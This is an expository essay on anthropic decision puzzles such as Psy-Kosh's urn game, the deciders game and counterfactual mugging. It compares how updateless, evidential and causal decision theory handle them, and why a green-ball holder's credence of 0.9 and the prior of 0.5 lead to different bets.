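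She can do both because of how updating changes the weights in this sum. The prior probability that the urn is mostly green and she holds a green ball is 0.45, and the prior probability that it is mostly red and she holds a green ball is 0.05. Updating removes the cases in which she holds a red ball and doubles the two remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Doubling the weights doubles the value of every option, so it doesn't change which is best. Removing the red-ball cases doesn't change it either, as long as nothing in them depends on what she does with a green ball. Dai likewise allowed a program to ignore the worlds that never give it the input in question, provided that they are also logically independent of its output.

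The slip meets the proviso because her score depends only on her own slip. The bet does not meet it, because the cases where she draws red also affect the value of "yes if green". Those cases contribute half of −45.60, or −22.80, while the cases where she draws green contribute half of +5.60, or +2.80.

Benja held that updating gives the correct belief and goes wrong only when someone uses that belief to choose. Yudkowsky went further in his response to the coloured rooms, arguing that a copy in a green room should stay at 50%. With marbles, that position costs money. Suppose a player holding a green marble can buy a private ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the urn is mostly green. The policy of buying it is worth (0.45)(0.20) − (0.05)(0.80) = +$0.05 per game, so a UDT player buys. A player whose credence had really stayed at 0.5 would turn it down.

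The answer of 0.9 depends on how the scores from the slips are combined. If the group instead received one score per game, equal to the average over all the slips, its expected score would be (1/2) ln x + (1/2) ln(1 − x), and the best number to write would be 0.5. UDT ranks policies, so under UDT the right number to report depends on what the report is for.

### The missing error

The deciders game was posed to find out what is wrong with the calculation that leads to $910. One participant in the later discussion complained that the task was to understand why that method fails, not to reproduce UDT's answer.

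UDT's supporters argue that the $910 leaves out the cases in which this person isn't a decider. Her policy still affects what the charity receives in those cases, because other people carry it out. They say that if she updates before choosing, she stops caring about results that still depend on the policy.

This account explains well why $910 is the wrong value for a policy, but it explains less well why a decider should value policies at all. A decider who thinks she is giving just one answer, with the others already settled, can accept the account and still object that $550 isn't the value of her answer either. To rule out her view, a supporter of UDT must also show, from facts about how the deciders reason, that they are in effect choosing together.

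### Boltzmann brains

In *Forcing Anthropics*, the post just before *Outlawing Anthropics*, Yudkowsky raised a difficulty for his own proposal. An unknown binary digit of pi determines whether an experimenter puts a billion copies of a person in green rooms and one in a red room, or one in a green room and a billion in red rooms. A copy who wakes in a red room might still assign 50% to each value of the digit, reasoning that somebody wakes in a red room either way, so she has learned nothing about it.

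Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, she doesn't believe that she is a Boltzmann brain, a momentary observer with false memories, thrown together by random motion. If chance produced every possible experience, the vast majority would be chaotic, but a few would be as orderly as hers. She can't reject this hypothesis because orderly experiences would be rare, since she has already said that the rarity of her situation under a hypothesis is no evidence against it. The hypothesis also seems simpler than the physics we believe in. She would then have to expect the world to dissolve at any moment, and she couldn't treat its failure to do so as evidence against the hypothesis. Yudkowsky refused to accept this, but he admitted that he could not explain his refusal without ill-defined notions such as the number of real processes that count as "me".

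Some readers denied that pure chance is a simple hypothesis. One can state it briefly, but to account for what an observer has actually seen, it must also specify which of its countless outputs is hers. That takes about as much information as listing her observations one by one. Others answered that she shouldn't give weight to the number of Boltzmann brains if she ignores the number of observers. Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about how simple the hypothesis is, not how many Boltzmann brains there are.

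Another answer was that if she is a momentary observer, she gains nothing from any decision, so she may as well choose on the assumption that the world is orderly. This argument suits UDT best, because a world in which every policy has the same result adds the same amount to every policy's total, whatever prior weight she gives that world. It does not settle what she should believe, which Yudkowsky was also asking. But his objection applies mainly to a person who refuses to hold updated credences. A player who writes 0.9 on her slip has updated hers, so she does not have to defend a general ban on learning from experience.

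### Known losses and fixed priors

An agent who pays Omega hands over $100 knowing that she will get nothing for it. Critics in the forum discussions argued that committing before the flip and paying after it are separate decisions made with different information, so a good reason to commit need not be a reason to pay. DiGiovanni's argument about planners and later selves leads to the same conclusion.

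Benja replies that the agent is determining the output of a computation, and that Omega's prediction depends on this computation in the tails world too. Even if she is certain that she is in the heads world, she can still affect what happens in the tails world, in the logical sense that matters to UDT. A critic can accept this and still decline to pay for benefits in a world she knows is not actual. The two sides then disagree about what should carry weight in a choice, and more arithmetic is unlikely to settle that.

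The urn game requires less of the player, because a green holder who votes no doesn't know that she is giving up money. Her credence that she is doing so is 0.9, but if the urn is mostly red, a unanimous yes would cost the group $52.

The prior may also be wrong. Suppose the experimenter secretly favours the mostly-green urn and picks it 95 times in 100. A unanimous yes would then earn (0.95)(12) + (0.05)(−52) = +$8.80 per game, but UDT players whose prior is 1/2 would refuse the bet. They need not refuse for ever if the experimenter reveals the urn after each game, because a policy can include an instruction such as "accept if nearly all of the last fifty urns were mostly green". Players will favour such a policy if their prior gives substantial probability to a biased experimenter.

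Yudkowsky defends updateless agents by arguing that, for such an agent, learning means responding to new information as her earlier self would have wanted, so she never has a reason to stay ignorant. His critics accept this description but object that the agent must decide in advance, using only her prior, which information may change her behaviour. Letting her acts depend on what other people do helps her respond well to them, but it can also let them exploit her.

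In a game from the early discussions, player A can cheat player B for a gain, and B can then punish A at some loss to himself. If A can predict B, an updateless B does well to adopt a policy of punishing, because A will then not cheat. But an updateless A can likewise resolve to cheat whatever B's policy is, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. Each policy works if the other player yields. If their priors lead both players to keep to these policies, A cheats, B punishes, and both are worse off than if either had yielded.

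None of this affects the refusal in the urn game, because the rules fix the prior at 1/2 and all twenty players know it and share the same goal.

### Selfish players

The equal split makes selfishness irrelevant in the original urn game, but other payment rules can change the plan. Suppose that in the deciders game each decider personally receives the sum that would have gone to the charity, and the others receive nothing. Before the flip, a selfish player's expected payoff is (1/2)(1/10)(100) + (1/2)(9/10)(1,000) = $455 from "yea if a decider" and (1/2)(700) = $350 from "nay if a decider". Once she learns that she is a decider, the figures double to $910 and $700. She favours yea both before and after learning her role, so a selfish player faces no conflict under this payment rule.

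The conflict can return if values change. Yudkowsky stipulated that the person in his coloured rooms cares about all the copies. If instead the original person cares about all the copies but each copy, once awake, cares only about itself, they value the bet differently. The original person values a unanimous yes at −$20. A copy that wakes in a green room gains $1 from the bet whichever way the coin fell, so it values the same yes at (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(1) = +$1. The copy still uses the prior probabilities, so the reversal comes from the change in utilities.

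Dai concluded that UDT is incompatible with this kind of selfishness. Two copies of a UDT agent care about the first copy to the same degree, because they share one utility function over whole worlds, whereas copies of an ordinary selfish human would each favour themselves. In *Where do selfish values come from?* he considered freezing such values, rewinding them to an earlier state, or even keeping an "irrational" decision theory, but reached no firm conclusion. He had not grown more confident by September 2023, when he published a post titled *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

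Armstrong traces part of the trouble to the word "selfish". In one of his cases, nobody exists at first, and an experimenter creates one person if a fair coin lands heads or two identical people if it lands tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one created. Everyone who exists can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 on tails.

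A "physically" selfish Beauty cares about Beauty alone, so she has no stake in the heads world that contains only Snow White. Her expected gain from buying is

(1/4)(−x) + (1/4)(0) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − (3/4)x,

and she buys at any price below £2/3. A "psychologically" selfish Beauty also cares about whoever exists alone on heads, because that person is exactly like her. Her expected gain is

(1/4)(−x) + (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

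and she stops buying at £1/2. The prior and the procedure are the same in both sums. Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* points out that heuristics such as asking what one would have committed to also fail in this case, because nobody existed before the flip to make a commitment. Armstrong instead uses a separate principle, that agents should decide alike in any two situations where the setup, the possible linked decisions and the resulting utilities match.

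A green holder can also defend the yes vote by appeal to her values. She might say that she accepts UDT but no longer cares what happens in games in which she draws red. If she gives all those cases the same fixed value, the prior sum favours yes by 2.80, and yes is the correct vote under SUDT. Benja accepted this arithmetic, on the ground that a decision theory shouldn't dictate what people value, but doubted that anyone has such values. In problems where a choice determines whether the agent will exist as a conscious observer, the same method requires a value for outcomes in which she doesn't, and nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that number. In the urn game, a player who used this method would stop caring about her red-ball losses once she saw that her ball was green, which seems a poor reason to change her values.

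## Whether a green-ball holder needs two probabilities

Updateless decision theory does not change the credence of 0.9, which is premise 1 of the argument for betting. Other readers of the problem kept ordinary decision theory and questioned that credence instead. Two of them concluded that 0.9 and 0.5 are both correct, each for a different purpose, and then argued at length about how the purposes differ.

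### "I see green" and "someone sees green"

The pseudonymous LessWrong author Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, relied on a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Since a credence must equal the average of its possible later values, an observation that a person was certain to make cannot change it. No player is certain to draw green. One who does has learned something, and Bayes' rule takes her to 0.9 as before. But both urns contain green balls, so it was certain that someone would draw one:

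P(mostly-green | someone drew green) = (1)(1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

He then valued the group bet with 1/2, because whatever colour our player draws, some people will hold green balls and they will decide. This gave him the same value as the planners, −20, so he refused the bet.

He raised the obvious objection himself: anyone who sees green is one of the deciders, so she and "a decider" are the same person and should not have different probabilities. He answered that "I" stands for someone who might have drawn either colour, while "decider" stands for someone who by definition holds green. The two descriptions can fit one person in one game without meaning the same thing. He compared this to two visitors who meet in a room, one of whom picked it at random while the other was always going to end up there. In Yudkowsky's building, a visitor who opens a random door and finds green walls should move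 to 0.9, but one whose guide always leads people to a green room should stay at 0.5.

Both numbers are correct frequencies. In 100 games the players draw about 1,000 green balls, 900 of them from the mostly-green urn (50 games with 18 each) and 100 from the mostly-red one (50 games with 2 each). So nine in ten green balls come from the mostly-green urn, although only half the games that contain a green ball use that urn. A commenter on dadadarren's *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* used a similar count to explain how saying yes could look best for each of the twenty players over the games in which that player draws green, and still be bad over all the games. Each mostly-green game appears in eighteen players' tallies and each mostly-red game in only two, so the players' separate sums give too much weight to the games that the group wins.

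The idea of using the second event was fourteen years old. In *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, the thread in which Psy-Kosh introduced the marbles, one participant argued that a correct update leaves the probability at 0.5, because the only thing the group can plan around is that someone gets green. The participant offered a smaller example. Two people draw two marbles, one of which is certainly green, while the other is green if a coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. A person who draws green should apparently assign heads

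(1)(1/2) / [(1)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/2)] = 2/3,

but the participant would have the planners tell green holders to assume 1/2. Only a fool, the participant admitted, would draw the red marble and stay uncertain about the coin.

Psy-Kosh replied that 2/3 was the right credence for whoever drew green. He said a peculiar payment scheme might change what that person should do, "but not magically change my epistemology". The participant thought they might be putting the same point differently, since he wasn't a Bayesian. By "updating" he meant only solving an equation set up from the group's point of view. Yudkowsky had wanted the copies in green rooms to stay at 50%, but he conceded in the same thread that anyone who draws a green marble should assign 90% to the mostly-green bucket.

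### A personal bet alongside the group bet

To show that one player can need both numbers at once, Ape in the coat added a second bet to the game. Every player, whatever colour they hold, guesses which way the coin fell, which amounts to guessing the urn. A right guess wins that player $10 and a wrong one loses $10, and nobody shares the result. For a green holder, guessing "mostly green" is worth

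(0.9)(10) − (0.1)(10) = +$8,

and a red holder can expect the same $8 from guessing "mostly red". A green holder should therefore bet on the mostly-green urn with her own money while refusing to bet on it with the group's. He claimed that any attempt to use the same probability for both bets would earn less.

The table gives each player's average winnings per game if all twenty follow the same method and are unanimous whenever they accept the group bet.

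| Probability used | Personal bet | Share of group bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own updated credence for both | +$8 | −$1 | +$7 |
| 1/2 for both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updated credence for the personal bet, 1/2 for the group bet | +$8 | $0 | +$8 |

(At 1/2 a player has no reason to prefer either guess, and one who ignores the colour of her ball averages zero.)

His method beats the two others in the table, but a player can also earn $8 using only one probability. A player who follows updateless decision theory uses the prior of 1/2 throughout. She calculates that the policy "guess the colour of your ball" is worth +$8 and that "yes if green" is worth −$20 to the group, so she adopts only the first. A player whose only credence is 0.9 also ends up with $8 if she refuses the group bet because she promised to. The extra bet shows, as the slips and the 80-cent ticket did, that the two offers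 require different answers, but not that a player needs two beliefs about the urn to give them.

### Dadadarren's two questions

In dadadarren's view the two numbers belong to two perspectives. He begins with two ordinary pairs of questions.

| | Before any news of a green ball | After it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who takes no part, offered +$12 or −$52 | Probability 0.5, refuse | Learns that some unspecified player holds green: still 0.5, refuse |
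| A player betting for herself, offered +$1 or −$3 | Probability 0.5, refuse | Draws a green ball: 0.9, accept |

Neither row is puzzling. The outsider already knew that somebody would hold green, so the news doesn't change the outsider's answer. The player's own bet has the same odds as Yudkowsky's paperclip bet, so a green ball raises its value from −$1 to +$0.60. She has learned something relevant, so she rightly changes her mind. According to dadadarren, the paradox comes from combining the outsider's first answer with the player's second and treating them as one person's change of mind.

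Several features of the puzzle together make a single vote look like a plan for everybody. Besides the equal split and the assumption that all the green holders decide alike, dadadarren blames the unanimity rule, which turns many votes into one outcome, and the heavy penalty for disagreement that some versions add.

He distinguishes a "coordination strategy" from a "personal strategy". A coordination strategy prescribes what all the players do. They work it out together from an impartial point of view, where nobody can use "I" to pick out a participant. The only news available from that point of view is that someone holds green, so the probability stays at 0.5. A personal strategy covers one player's act, treats other people's behaviour as an input, and uses the green holder's probability of 0.9. A green holder who values a unanimous yes at +$5.60 has used her personal probability to predict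 what everyone will do, then treated that prediction as if it were a new joint plan.

To make the distinction easier to see, dadadarren changed who gets the money. Suppose only the players with red balls share the group's total, and the same twenty people play many times. With the mostly-green urn, two people share $12 and get $6 each. With the mostly-red urn, eighteen people share the $52 loss and pay about $2.89 each. Before the draw, the agreement to say yes is worth

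(1/2)(2/20)(6) + (1/2)(18/20)(−52/18) = 0.30 − 1.30 = −$1

to each player, exactly as it was under the equal split, so they should still agree on no. Once a player draws green, however, her vote cannot affect her own winnings in that round. Her personal strategy is to do as she likes, while the coordination strategy still tells her to refuse. Hardly anybody would call this a paradox.

The variant separates a player's interest from the group's, but it doesn't test the two probabilities. A green holder has nothing at stake, so she is indifferent whether her probability is 0.9, 0.5 or any other number. If she cares about the group's total, the original puzzle returns unchanged. The deciders game is a bigger problem for an account based on personal payoffs, because the conflict still arises even though no decider has a personal payoff to maximise. In that game, dadadarren's distinction reduces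 to the difference between choosing one answer and choosing everyone's.

### Neal's outsider

In the discussion of his own post, Radford Neal insisted that the probability after drawing green is 9/10, and he compared people who deny this to people who think civil engineers are wrong about the stresses in bridges. Drawing green is new evidence, so the belief should change, and only the decision is open to dispute.

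He accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a green holder should now believe a unanimous yes would be good for the group, and that if she could cheat and force all the others to accept, and had no scruples about it, she would be right to do so. The expected gain is again $5.60. That is correct if she is the only player who could do this. If all twenty could, and did so whenever they drew green, they would force the bet through in every game and lose $20 on average. So even a player who correctly believes that unanimity would be good can't decide what to do from that belief alone when others are in the same position.

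Neal replied to dadadarren that the game contains no outsider. He agreed that an observer who learns only that somebody has drawn green has learned nothing, and that such an observer should stop the bet if he could overrule the players for their own good. But the rules give nobody that power, since individual players make all the decisions, and Neal could not see where a second perspective came from. Dadadarren granted that nobody forces the players' votes, but said that by committing to coordinate, they commit to the move the impartial observer would choose.

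Neal then described a better-informed outsider, who knows that exactly one participant is blonde, six foot two and barefoot, with a mole on the left cheek and a bruise on the right thumb. He asks whether the person who fits that description has drawn green, and hears that she has. He should now update his probability to 0.9 and enforce the bet if he has the power. He never uses the word "I". Dadadarren recognised the example as an application of Neal's own approach to anthropic problems, which replaces "I" with a full description of a person's evidence. He said he disagreed with that approach and that neither was likely to persuade the other.

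The example doesn't depend on Neal's wider theory, though. An outsider who learns that one named player has a green ball has sampled the urn once, and anybody who accepts Bayes' rule will then give the mostly-green urn a probability of 0.9. This requires that he chose the player before he knew the colour. Suppose instead that an assistant looks at all the balls, picks one of the green holders at random and reports that Ann has green. The chance of that report is (18/20)(1/18) = 1/20 with the mostly-green urn and (2/20)(1/2) = 1/20 with the mostly-red one. The report is equally likely either way, so he stays at 1/2.

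A player can reach 1/2 by the same route if the experimenter picks one green holder at random, asks only her, and lets her answer settle the bet. Drawing green gives her odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the mostly-green urn. But a green holder has 1 chance in 18 of being asked if the urn is mostly green, and 1 chance in 2 if it is mostly red. Being asked therefore multiplies her odds by (1/18)/(1/2) = 1/9, which brings them back to even. She then values the bet at −$20, as the planners do.

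So an outsider can have good reason to believe 0.9, and a player speaking for herself 0.5, because of what each has learned and how they learned it. Dadadarren's first-person perspective may be more useful for Yudkowsky's copies, who share every memory and physical feature. It seems unnecessary in the urn game, which dadadarren himself called simpler than most anthropic puzzles because a real random process assigns the balls.

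### What the two authors say against each other

Dadadarren objects that Ape in the coat reasons backwards. He thinks a person should first find the right probability and then use it to evaluate any bet. As he reads Ape's method, the player looks at the bet and then picks the probability that avoids an embarrassing result, which he calls "A practice of fitting theory to results." He also dislikes the replacement of "I" by "a decider, who always sees green". It reminds him of the self-sampling assumption, the rule in anthropic reasoning that people should think of themselves as random picks from some class of observers. He has long rejected that assumption.

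Ape in the coat denied that his probabilities come from the bets. He said that both conditional probabilities exist before anyone offers a wager, and that the wager only determines which one is relevant. He compared himself to somebody who hears one party insist that the sky is always blue and another that it is always black, and who suggests checking whether it is day or night. Switching answers like this is not unprincipled. In the discussion of his own post, he had also argued against readers who thought that a probability means nothing until someone specifies a bet. He told them that one could check a probability without betting, by simulating the experiment many times and counting the outcomes.

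Counting settles each number only after someone has chosen which cases to count. A simulation returns 0.9 if it tallies green balls and 0.5 if it tallies games containing a green ball. A person can tell day from night before deciding what colour the sky ought to be. The reply to dadadarren succeeds only if there is a similarly independent way to tell which tally a given decision requires.

Ape in the coat objected to the role dadadarren gives the word "I". Dadadarren treats the first-person perspective as basic, something that no objective description can replace. Ape in the coat holds that probability theory has no use for personal identity. It deals in possible outcomes and their probabilities, so two people who can observe the same outcomes of a coin toss are mathematically interchangeable. He could get the same two probabilities from the events a person might observe, so he asked what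 the first-person perspective added. Dadadarren answered that it made his theory predictable, because one can work out in advance what it implies, including conclusions that many people dislike, such as that two people who share all their information may still rightly disagree.

Neal also challenged Ape in the coat. He asked whether one person becomes a different person for each decision if "I" and "the decider" are different entities. In real life, he said, "I" is unambiguous because a list of facts about the speaker can always replace it. Ape in the coat replied that a person counts as different only for each set of possible outcomes in the model. This keeps the mathematics consistent but requires an odd way of talking. "The decider holds a green ball" is as uninformative as "the winner of the lottery holds the winning ticket", because both are certain, whereas "I am a decider" is informative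 in the way "I won" is. In the deciders game, a player learns only that she is a decider, and this takes her credence to 0.9.

### When everyone else has said yes

Dadadarren asked Ape in the coat which probability a player should use in a hard case. She draws green and learns that all the others have said yes, but not how many others there were.

Ape in the coat said she should accept because she has become the only decider. The probability given that any decider sees green is then the same as the probability given that she does, and both are 0.9. Dadadarren found this puzzling, because the others voted too and their votes count as much as hers. If she is "the only decider" because her answer will settle whether the bet goes ahead, the same is true when she assumes that everybody will decide as she does, and Ape in the coat had prescribed 0.5 for that case. If she is the only decider because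 only her vote now makes a difference, each of the other green holders could say the same.

The answer itself is right, at least if she was sure in advance that the others would say yes. If each of them might have refused, their agreement would be evidence about the urn, since one other person is more likely to agree than all seventeen are. Saying yes is worth +$5.60 to her, and saying no is worth nothing. Neal had defended the same answer to a reader who maintained that a green holder should never vote yes, whatever the others do. He argued entirely from the point of view before the draw, and the reader conceded. We will call the player Ann and assume that the others always say yes.

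| Urn and Ann's ball | Probability | Group payoff if Ann says no on green | Group payoff if Ann says yes on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly-green, Ann has green | 9/20 | 0 | +12 |
| Mostly-green, Ann has red | 1/20 | +12 | +12 |
| Mostly-red, Ann has green | 1/20 | 0 | −52 |
| Mostly-red, Ann has red | 9/20 | −52 | −52 |
| Expected value | | −22.80 | −20 |

The group loses an average of $22.80 per game if Ann always refuses on green, and $20 if she accepts. Her refusal cannot reduce the loss to zero, because the bet also goes ahead whenever she draws red. The bet is usually a good one when she has the power to stop it.

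Voting yes has the higher total even in the table, which uses the prior of 1/2 throughout, so the case does not establish Dadadarren's view that 0.9 is the number to use. Dadadarren thought that a player who used 0.5 would refuse and earn less over many games. The table's two totals differ by $2.80, which is half of $5.60, because Ann holds green in half the games. Updating does not change which vote is better, provided that both calculations hold the other players' votes fixed.

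Both calculations also give −$20 for the joint plan, as long as the updated one includes the red-ball cases. Either probability therefore gives the right answer to both problems. The answer changes from no to yes because the second problem is to choose only Ann's vote, not everyone's.

### One credence and a second conditional probability

Standard probability theory allows one event to have different probabilities given different conditions. Both 0.9 and 0.5 can be calculated from one list of possible games that records the urn and the colour of each player's ball. So Neal was too harsh when he said Ape in the coat had abandoned standard theory to let one person hold two probabilities for the same event. Ape in the coat replied that the events differ. The events he conditions on do differ ("this person sees green" and "any person sees green"), but he wants the probability of the same claim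 in both cases.

A credence, however, is a probability given everything a person knows. A green holder knows that someone holds green, and she also knows that she does. The second fact implies the first, so adding the first leaves her at 0.9. The 0.5 is what she would believe if she forgot the colour of her ball. She can calculate it and use it to evaluate a plan, as the planners did, but it isn't a second credence about the urn. Ape in the coat gave 0.9 as his personal probability when dadadarren asked him directly, so he, dadadarren and Neal would all have answered 0.9 if asked for a single number.

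They have more trouble saying when to use the other number. Ape in the coat's test is whether the bet depends on a particular player seeing green or on anyone seeing it. This works when Ann is the only voter, and in the original game if all the green holders vote as one. It fails in the hard case, where the payoffs, the unanimity rule and the colour of Ann's ball are the same as in the original game, and people with green balls will still decide the matter when she draws red. Since the terms of the bet haven't changed, the test should still give 0.5. He gets 0.9 only by calling her the sole decider, which depends on how her vote relates to the others' and not on the terms of the bet.

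Dadadarren's test handles the hard case better. A player who takes the others' votes as given is choosing a personal strategy, so she uses 0.9 and says yes. But one of his readers, who largely agreed with him, still had no good way of telling which perspective to apply to which problem. Dadadarren answers that a player who is committed to coordinating should keep saying no, and one who isn't may think for herself, even if everyone who does so ends up poorer. This describes both kinds of player well enough but doesn't tell a green holder which kind to be. If she treats the agreement as binding, she can refuse without consulting either probability. If she reopens the question, she needs to know whether the other green holders' votes will change with hers, which she can't learn from the colour of her ball.

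## Treating the other players' choices as tied to one's own

The second premise of the argument for betting is that the other green holders will decide as the player does. This lets her treat her vote as if it were everyone's, even if she doesn't believe her vote causes theirs. But people who accept the premise can mean quite different things by it, some much easier to believe than others.

### Copies, similar people and mere evidence

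The premise is safest in Yudkowsky's coloured rooms. The copies in green rooms have the same memories and values and see the same green walls, so they should reach the same decision. Armstrong adds that each copy knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. He thinks this gives them strong grounds for what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the use of such common knowledge to reach a common goal. Copies that decide at random may still vote differently, even though each has the same probability of saying yes.

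Twenty ordinary people have much less in common. They share the rules, the odds and the aim, and each green holder has the same kind of evidence, so an argument that convinces one may well convince the rest. But one of them may distrust the argument, make an arithmetic mistake or feel bound by her promise. Armstrong gives an example in which similarity is enough to tie agents' choices together at some prices but not at others. Two agents who serve the same cause can each buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p extra. If the price is below about 67p or above about 72p, agents who believe they will choose alike will do so. Between those prices, agents who rely on that belief could choose differently.

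On the weakest reading of the tie between players' choices, a player's vote is only evidence about the others' votes. If she has no idea how people respond to this game, she can treat her own response as a small sample. If she already knows her companions well, she learns little more about them from her own vote.

Causal decision theory ignores the connection on all three readings, even for exact copies, because one player's choice has no effect on another's. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts it. It values an act by the outcomes a person should expect on learning that she has chosen it:

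value of act A = Σ P(outcome | A and everything she knows) × U(outcome).

A green holder who uses everything she knows takes the colour of her ball into account. If she is certain that the others will match her vote, she again values yes at 10.80 − 5.20 = +5.60 and no at zero. She votes yes, the other green holders do the same, and the group takes a bet that loses money on average.

This is awkward for evidential decision theory, because treating similar people's choices as tied to one's own often leads to better outcomes, as when identical agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The players in the urn game coordinate just as well, but on the act the planners rejected.

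The correlation doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Let q be the chance that, if she says yes and the urn is mostly green, all seventeen other green holders also say yes. Let r be the chance that, if she says yes and the urn is mostly red, the one other green holder also says yes. Saying yes is then worth 10.80q − 5.20r, which is positive whenever q is more than about 48% of r. Saying no is worth zero because it cancels the bet whatever the others do.

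### Eighteen claims to one win

A common diagnosis is that the evidential bettor counts the number of green holders twice. The ratio of 18 green holders to 2 first raises her credence to 0.9. She then credits her own "yes" with the whole result of the bet, and every other green holder does the same.

| Urn | Green holders | Result each one claims | Sum of their claims | What the group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
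| Mostly-green | 18 | +$12 | +$216 | +$12 |
| Mostly-red | 2 | −$52 | −$104 | −$52 |

The green holders' claims total (216 − 104)/2 = +$56 per game on average. An average game has ten green holders, so each claim averages +$5.60. But the group's actual result averages −$20 per game.

This also explains why the conflict remains in the paperclip version, where nobody receives money but eighteen agents can each claim to have brought about the same paperclip.

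*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses a case from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which the repetition is easier to see. A person gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, then checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. The calculator reports that the statement is true. Christiano thinks she should now clearly bet at 99%. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $999 if it is false. If she is acting alone, the bet's expected value is (0.99)(1) − (0.01)(999) = −$9, so she should refuse.

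Now suppose that N copies of her face the same offer, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true". If it is false, 0.01N copies do. An agent who first updates and then adds up the results for everyone who shares her observation gets

(0.99)(0.99N)(1) − (0.01)(0.01N)(999) = +0.88N,

and accepts. Odds of 99 to 1 have entered the sum twice, once as her credence and once as a headcount, so she bets as though they were 9,801 to 1. With the prior of 1/2 in place of her credence, the sum is (0.5)(0.99N)(1) − (0.5)(0.01N)(999) = −4.5N, and she refuses. Christiano would therefore keep evidential decision theory but not feed it updated beliefs.

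### Dividing the responsibility

The second count can go instead of the first. Nick Bostrom suggested this to Yudkowsky in conversation, and Yudkowsky reported it in his 2009 post. Each agent updates as usual but takes credit for only a share of the result. In the paperclip version, an agent in a green room is one-eighteenth responsible for creating a paperclip if the digit came up heads, and half responsible for destroying three if it came up tails. Her yes is worth

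(0.9)(1/18) − (0.1)(3/2) = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 paperclips.

In the urn game the same rule gives

(0.9)(12/18) + (0.1)(−52/2) = 0.60 − 2.60 = −2.

The green holder keeps her credence of 0.9, still assumes that the others will vote as she does, and refuses the bet.

For the deciders game, the values are

- yea: (0.9)(1,000/9) + (0.1)(100/1) = 100 + 10 = 110
- nay: (0.9)(700/9) + (0.1)(700/1) = 70 + 70 = 140

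so the decider says nay. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that one could build this into the rules. The experimenter would split the donation equally among the deciders, and each would pass on her part to the charity. The $110 and $140 are then the sums a decider can expect to pass through her own hands.

These figures are the planners' figures on a smaller scale. The −2 is −20 divided by 10, the expected number of green holders, while 110 and 140 are 550 and 700 divided by 5, the expected number of deciders. The proof is short. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, let n(w) be the number of the N players who have a vote in it, and let V(w) be what the group gets there from some joint act. Every player has the same chance of a vote, which is n(w)/N in world w. Write m for the expected number of voters, Σ P(w) × n(w). A player's overall chance of having a vote is m/N,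 so by Bayes' rule

P(w | I have a vote) = P(w) × (n(w)/N) / (m/N) = P(w) × n(w) / m.

Her share of the result in that world is V(w)/n(w). If she multiplies each share by her credence in the world and adds up the products, n(w) cancels:

Σ [P(w) × n(w) / m] × [V(w) / n(w)] = (1/m) × Σ P(w) × V(w).

The sum on the right is the value of the joint act before the game. Since m is the same whichever act the players choose, a voter who divides responsibility must rank the acts in the same order as the planners did.

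The proof requires at least one voter in every world where the joint act makes a difference. Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet this condition, because Omega asks nobody to pay if the coin lands tails. Once Omega has asked, the agent's credence in tails is zero, so the tails payoff adds nothing to her expected utility, however the remaining payoffs are divided. She therefore refuses to pay, whereas an agent who follows updateless decision theory pays. The two proposals agree about the urn game but are not equivalent.

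### Whether the division is more than a repair

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Bostrom's idea was "Ewwww", although he admitted that he wasn't comfortable with the alternative that led to Boltzmann brains either. A critic in a later forum discussion objected that decision theory is about achieving one's goals, so shares of blame have no place in it. The critic also thought it trivial that the division produces the desired answer. The proof supports this complaint, because updating multiplies the weight of each world by the number of voters in it and the division removes the same factor. If the payoff in each world can be rescaled like this, the same credences can support very different choices.

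A defender of the idea compared two voting rules. Under one, ten people bring about a policy only if they all vote yes. Under the other, each yes vote brings about one-tenth of the policy. If all ten are certain to vote alike, the two rules seem to be equivalent in practice.

We can change the urn game in the same way. Suppose each green holder's yes separately earns the group 12/18 of a dollar, or about 67 cents, if the urn is mostly green, and costs it $26 if the urn is mostly red. A unanimous yes still yields +12 or −52. But the division is now part of the rules rather than a repair, so the −2 is the expected effect of one vote. A causal decision theorist with a credence of 0.9 that the urn is mostly green therefore refuses, and she needs no view about the other voters.

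In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/3, because there are two possible awakenings on tails and only one on heads. "Halfers" say she should stay at 1/2. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that in additive games, where the payoffs from separate choices add up, a causal decision theorist who is a thirder always maximises her expected total winnings, while one who is a halfer sometimes fails to. In other games, she can fail to maximise them even if her credences are correct, because she can't coordinate with her past and future selves.

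The unanimity rule makes the urn game non-additive, and in such a game dividing the payoffs works only when the votes move together. Ann therefore has to know how the votes depend on one another before she can decide what share to claim. When she was the only voter, her yes was worth +5.60 after she drew green. Dividing by the number of green holders would give −2, and she would turn down a good bet. She has to divide by the number of people who take part in the decision, which is one. But dividing by the number of voters also fails if the other green holders vote and are certain to say yes. It again gives −2, although yes is then the better vote.

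Armstrong concludes instead that nobody can infer a person's probabilities from her choices alone, because an evidential decision theorist who is a halfer generally acts like a causal decision theorist who is a thirder. Her choices also depend on how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision. In his 2012 report *Anthropics*, he complained that treatments of such problems put too much emphasis on probabilities and ignored whether the copies regard their actions as linked.

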